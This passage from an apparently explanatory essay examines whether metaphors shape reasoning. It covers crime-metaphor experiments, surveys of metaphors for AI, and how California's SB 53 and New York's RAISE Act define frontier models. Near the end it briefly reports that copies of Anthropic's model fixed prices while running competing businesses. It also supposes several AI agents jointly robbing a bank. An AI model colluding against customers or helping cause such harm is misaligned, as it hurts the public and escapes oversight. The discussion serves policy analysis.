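Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, replaced the open question with a list of possible measures and again reported an effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up this version. They added a neutral text, "Crime is a problem", and wrote versions without the other suggestive phrases. People ranked five measures, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The average scores, from 0 to 2, were as follows:

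| Experiment | People | Problem | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, in Dutch | 253 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| United States | 259 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| United States, without questions beforehand | 252 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| United States, larger sample | 1,026 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

None of the differences between metaphors was statistically significant, and removing the suggestive phrases didn't matter either. In the largest experiment, about 53% of the beast group ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of the virus group. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the beast metaphor runs from about 10 percentage points less enforcement to 5 points more. An effect as large as the original 18 points is therefore very unlikely in this design, though a small one is possible.

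Steen and colleagues didn't repeat the open question from 2011, so that result could still be right. Seeing a list may remind people of options that the metaphor would otherwise have kept them from considering. But the earlier studies also found effects when they used lists, so this can't be the whole explanation. The list was also uneven, since three of its five measures, including neighbourhood watch programmes, counted as enforcement. Someone who ranked them at random would score 1.2 on average.

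*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) later reported that public opinion on crime had shifted but that the metaphors still had an influence. On this evidence, a metaphor can sometimes change people's answers, but a single word cannot be relied on to do so.

Steen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a metaphor matters only when people need it to understand the subject. If this is right, analogies for AI could have more influence than "beast" or "virus" did for crime, because most people already have some idea of what crime is, but very few have watched a thousand agents work together.

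### The metaphors people offer for AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" for *From tools to thieves*, and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant at 8%, while only 0.5% of answers compared AI to a thief.

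A brain is close to the single-mind analogy, and an assistant is one worker. None of the 20 groups is a workforce, a firm or a society, although one group of living things includes ecosystems. The question's wording may partly explain this, because "AI is like" prompts people to name one thing. Most people at the time also knew AI as a single chatbot. Making Science Public (2025), a blog, reports that AI metaphors have since changed and that researchers have published dozens of papers on them.

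People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But the metaphors explained only a small part of the variation in trust. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12%. The 20 metaphor groups added three percentage points, and measures of how warm, competent and humanlike each metaphor made AI seem added another six.

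The survey can't show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first. Calling AI a thief might make someone distrust it, but a person who already distrusts AI might also choose that word, and an illustrator who has lost work to AI might distrust it and call it a thief because of that loss. People also wrote their metaphor just before they rated their trust, so writing "thief" could have lowered the rating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause, but they still advise developers to choose their figurative language carefully. That will help only if metaphors affect trust as well as reflecting it.

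None of these studies compares describing AI as a single mind with describing it as many workers. A direct test would give everyone the same facts (for example, that a company runs 1,000 copies of one model), vary only whether the first sentence calls the system "a mind", "a workforce", "a firm" or "a system", and then ask what the government should do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in support for testing before release, researchers would need about 385 people for each version, or about 1,560 if support rose only to 55%.

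Keeping the facts the same is especially important when testing metaphors for AI. Readers learn nothing new about crime from "crime is a beast", but they learn from "AI is a workforce of copies" that there are many units and that these are alike. If this changes their minds, they may be responding sensibly to information.

### Metaphors in policy debates

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI. Maas argues that metaphors can affect policy at five points: what engineers invent, which effects academics study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislators and judges respond.

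Maas also lists what each analogy emphasises. Calling AI a mind raises questions about consciousness. Calling it an agent draws attention to incentives and to harmful interactions between several agents. Comparing it to markets or bureaucracies raises questions of bias and control. The list has no entry for many copies of one worker. The closest entry is "labor substitute", which raises questions about retraining and compensation.

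Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests that they copy and paste other people's work. Defenders of the systems compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Each side chose the comparison that helped its case, so the metaphors expressed positions the speakers already held, but they could still influence a judge who had not yet taken a position.

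Other examples are harder to interpret. For more than a decade the US military described cyberspace as a domain of war, like land or sea, and Maas writes that this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But hacking was a growing threat, and the military might have created a similar command without that metaphor. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's view that figures of speech could determine the shape of AI policy. His cases make that plausible, but unlike an experiment, they can't show what would have happened with a different metaphor.

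### What the California and New York laws regulate

Two US state laws show which unit legislators have chosen in practice. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws regulate frontier models and the companies that train them:

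- A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later training its developer gave it. By the formula used earlier to count copies, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach this at about 1.1 trillion parameters.
- A frontier developer is whoever trains such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
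- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

The definitions suit a single model well. They also work for a population of copies, because every copy runs the same model and the same developer is responsible for all of them. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally and of releasing them. But the threshold depends only on training, so a company running ten copies can have the same duties as one running ten million.

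The laws reach less far when the ability comes from a mixed group of agents:

| Source of the ability | Duties under the two laws |
|---|---|
| One frontier model, running as any number of copies | Its developer is responsible |
| Several developers' frontier models working together | Each developer is responsible for its own model, but nobody has to assess the group |
| Many models, each below the threshold | None |
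| A company that connects other developers' agents | None, unless it also trains a frontier model |

Neither law defines a term for an agent or a group of models, and both add up the computing used to train and modify one model, not the computing behind separate models. If 20 specialised models each took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, their total would be four times the threshold, but none would be a frontier model. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe could therefore fall outside both laws if it consisted mostly of such specialists. A lawyer could argue that the network counts as one model, because both laws define an AI model broadly as a "machine-based system", but that reading would be strained given how the laws count computing.

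Suppose instead that an agent built on one company's frontier model finds a flaw in a bank's software, an agent built on a second company's frontier model writes the attack, and an agent built on a small model moves $2 billion out of the bank. Both laws exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first two developers therefore can't rely on this exclusion merely because other agents took part. The small model's developer has no duties under either law.

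The first two developers may also not realise what happened, because the first may see only what looks like an ordinary security test and the second only a request for code. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Neither deadline helps if no developer recognises the incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the bank could alert the authorities.

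New York also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. This doesn't excuse the developer, but in a long chain of agents each company could blame the others.

Some harms that groups of agents can cause aren't on the list. Anthropic's copies fixed prices when they ran competing businesses. If real agents did this and cost customers $2 billion over several years, this probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because price-fixing isn't one of the listed acts and the losses might not come from a single incident. Competition law could still apply, since New York's act leaves duties under other laws in place.

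### Whether a metaphor led to these definitions

The texts don't show that legislators left these gaps because they imagined AI as a single mind. Practical reasons could have led to the same choice. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A training run does well on all three because one company carries it out and the computing it uses is measurable. A network of agents may have different members every day. A legislator who expected AI to resemble a market might still choose to regulate models, because they are easier to identify.

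The laws also share a history. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the bill back to SB 1047, a 2024 proposal that also concerned the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to propose a framework. New York then brought its own law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The two states' use of the same unit is therefore weak evidence that legislators everywhere think of AI in the same way.

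Both laws contain metaphors from Maas's list, including "frontier", which suggests danger, opportunity and unsettled territory, and "foundation", which suggests a base that others can adapt. These words may affect how people talk about the companies involved, but the laws define both terms, and those definitions determine which models count.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It could suggest a different threshold, but covering groups of agents would probably require new legislation. New York's regulators can add reporting requirements themselves if these would improve safety and transparency. They could ask developers how their models behave alongside other companies' agents, but a company that only connects those agents would still not have to report anything.
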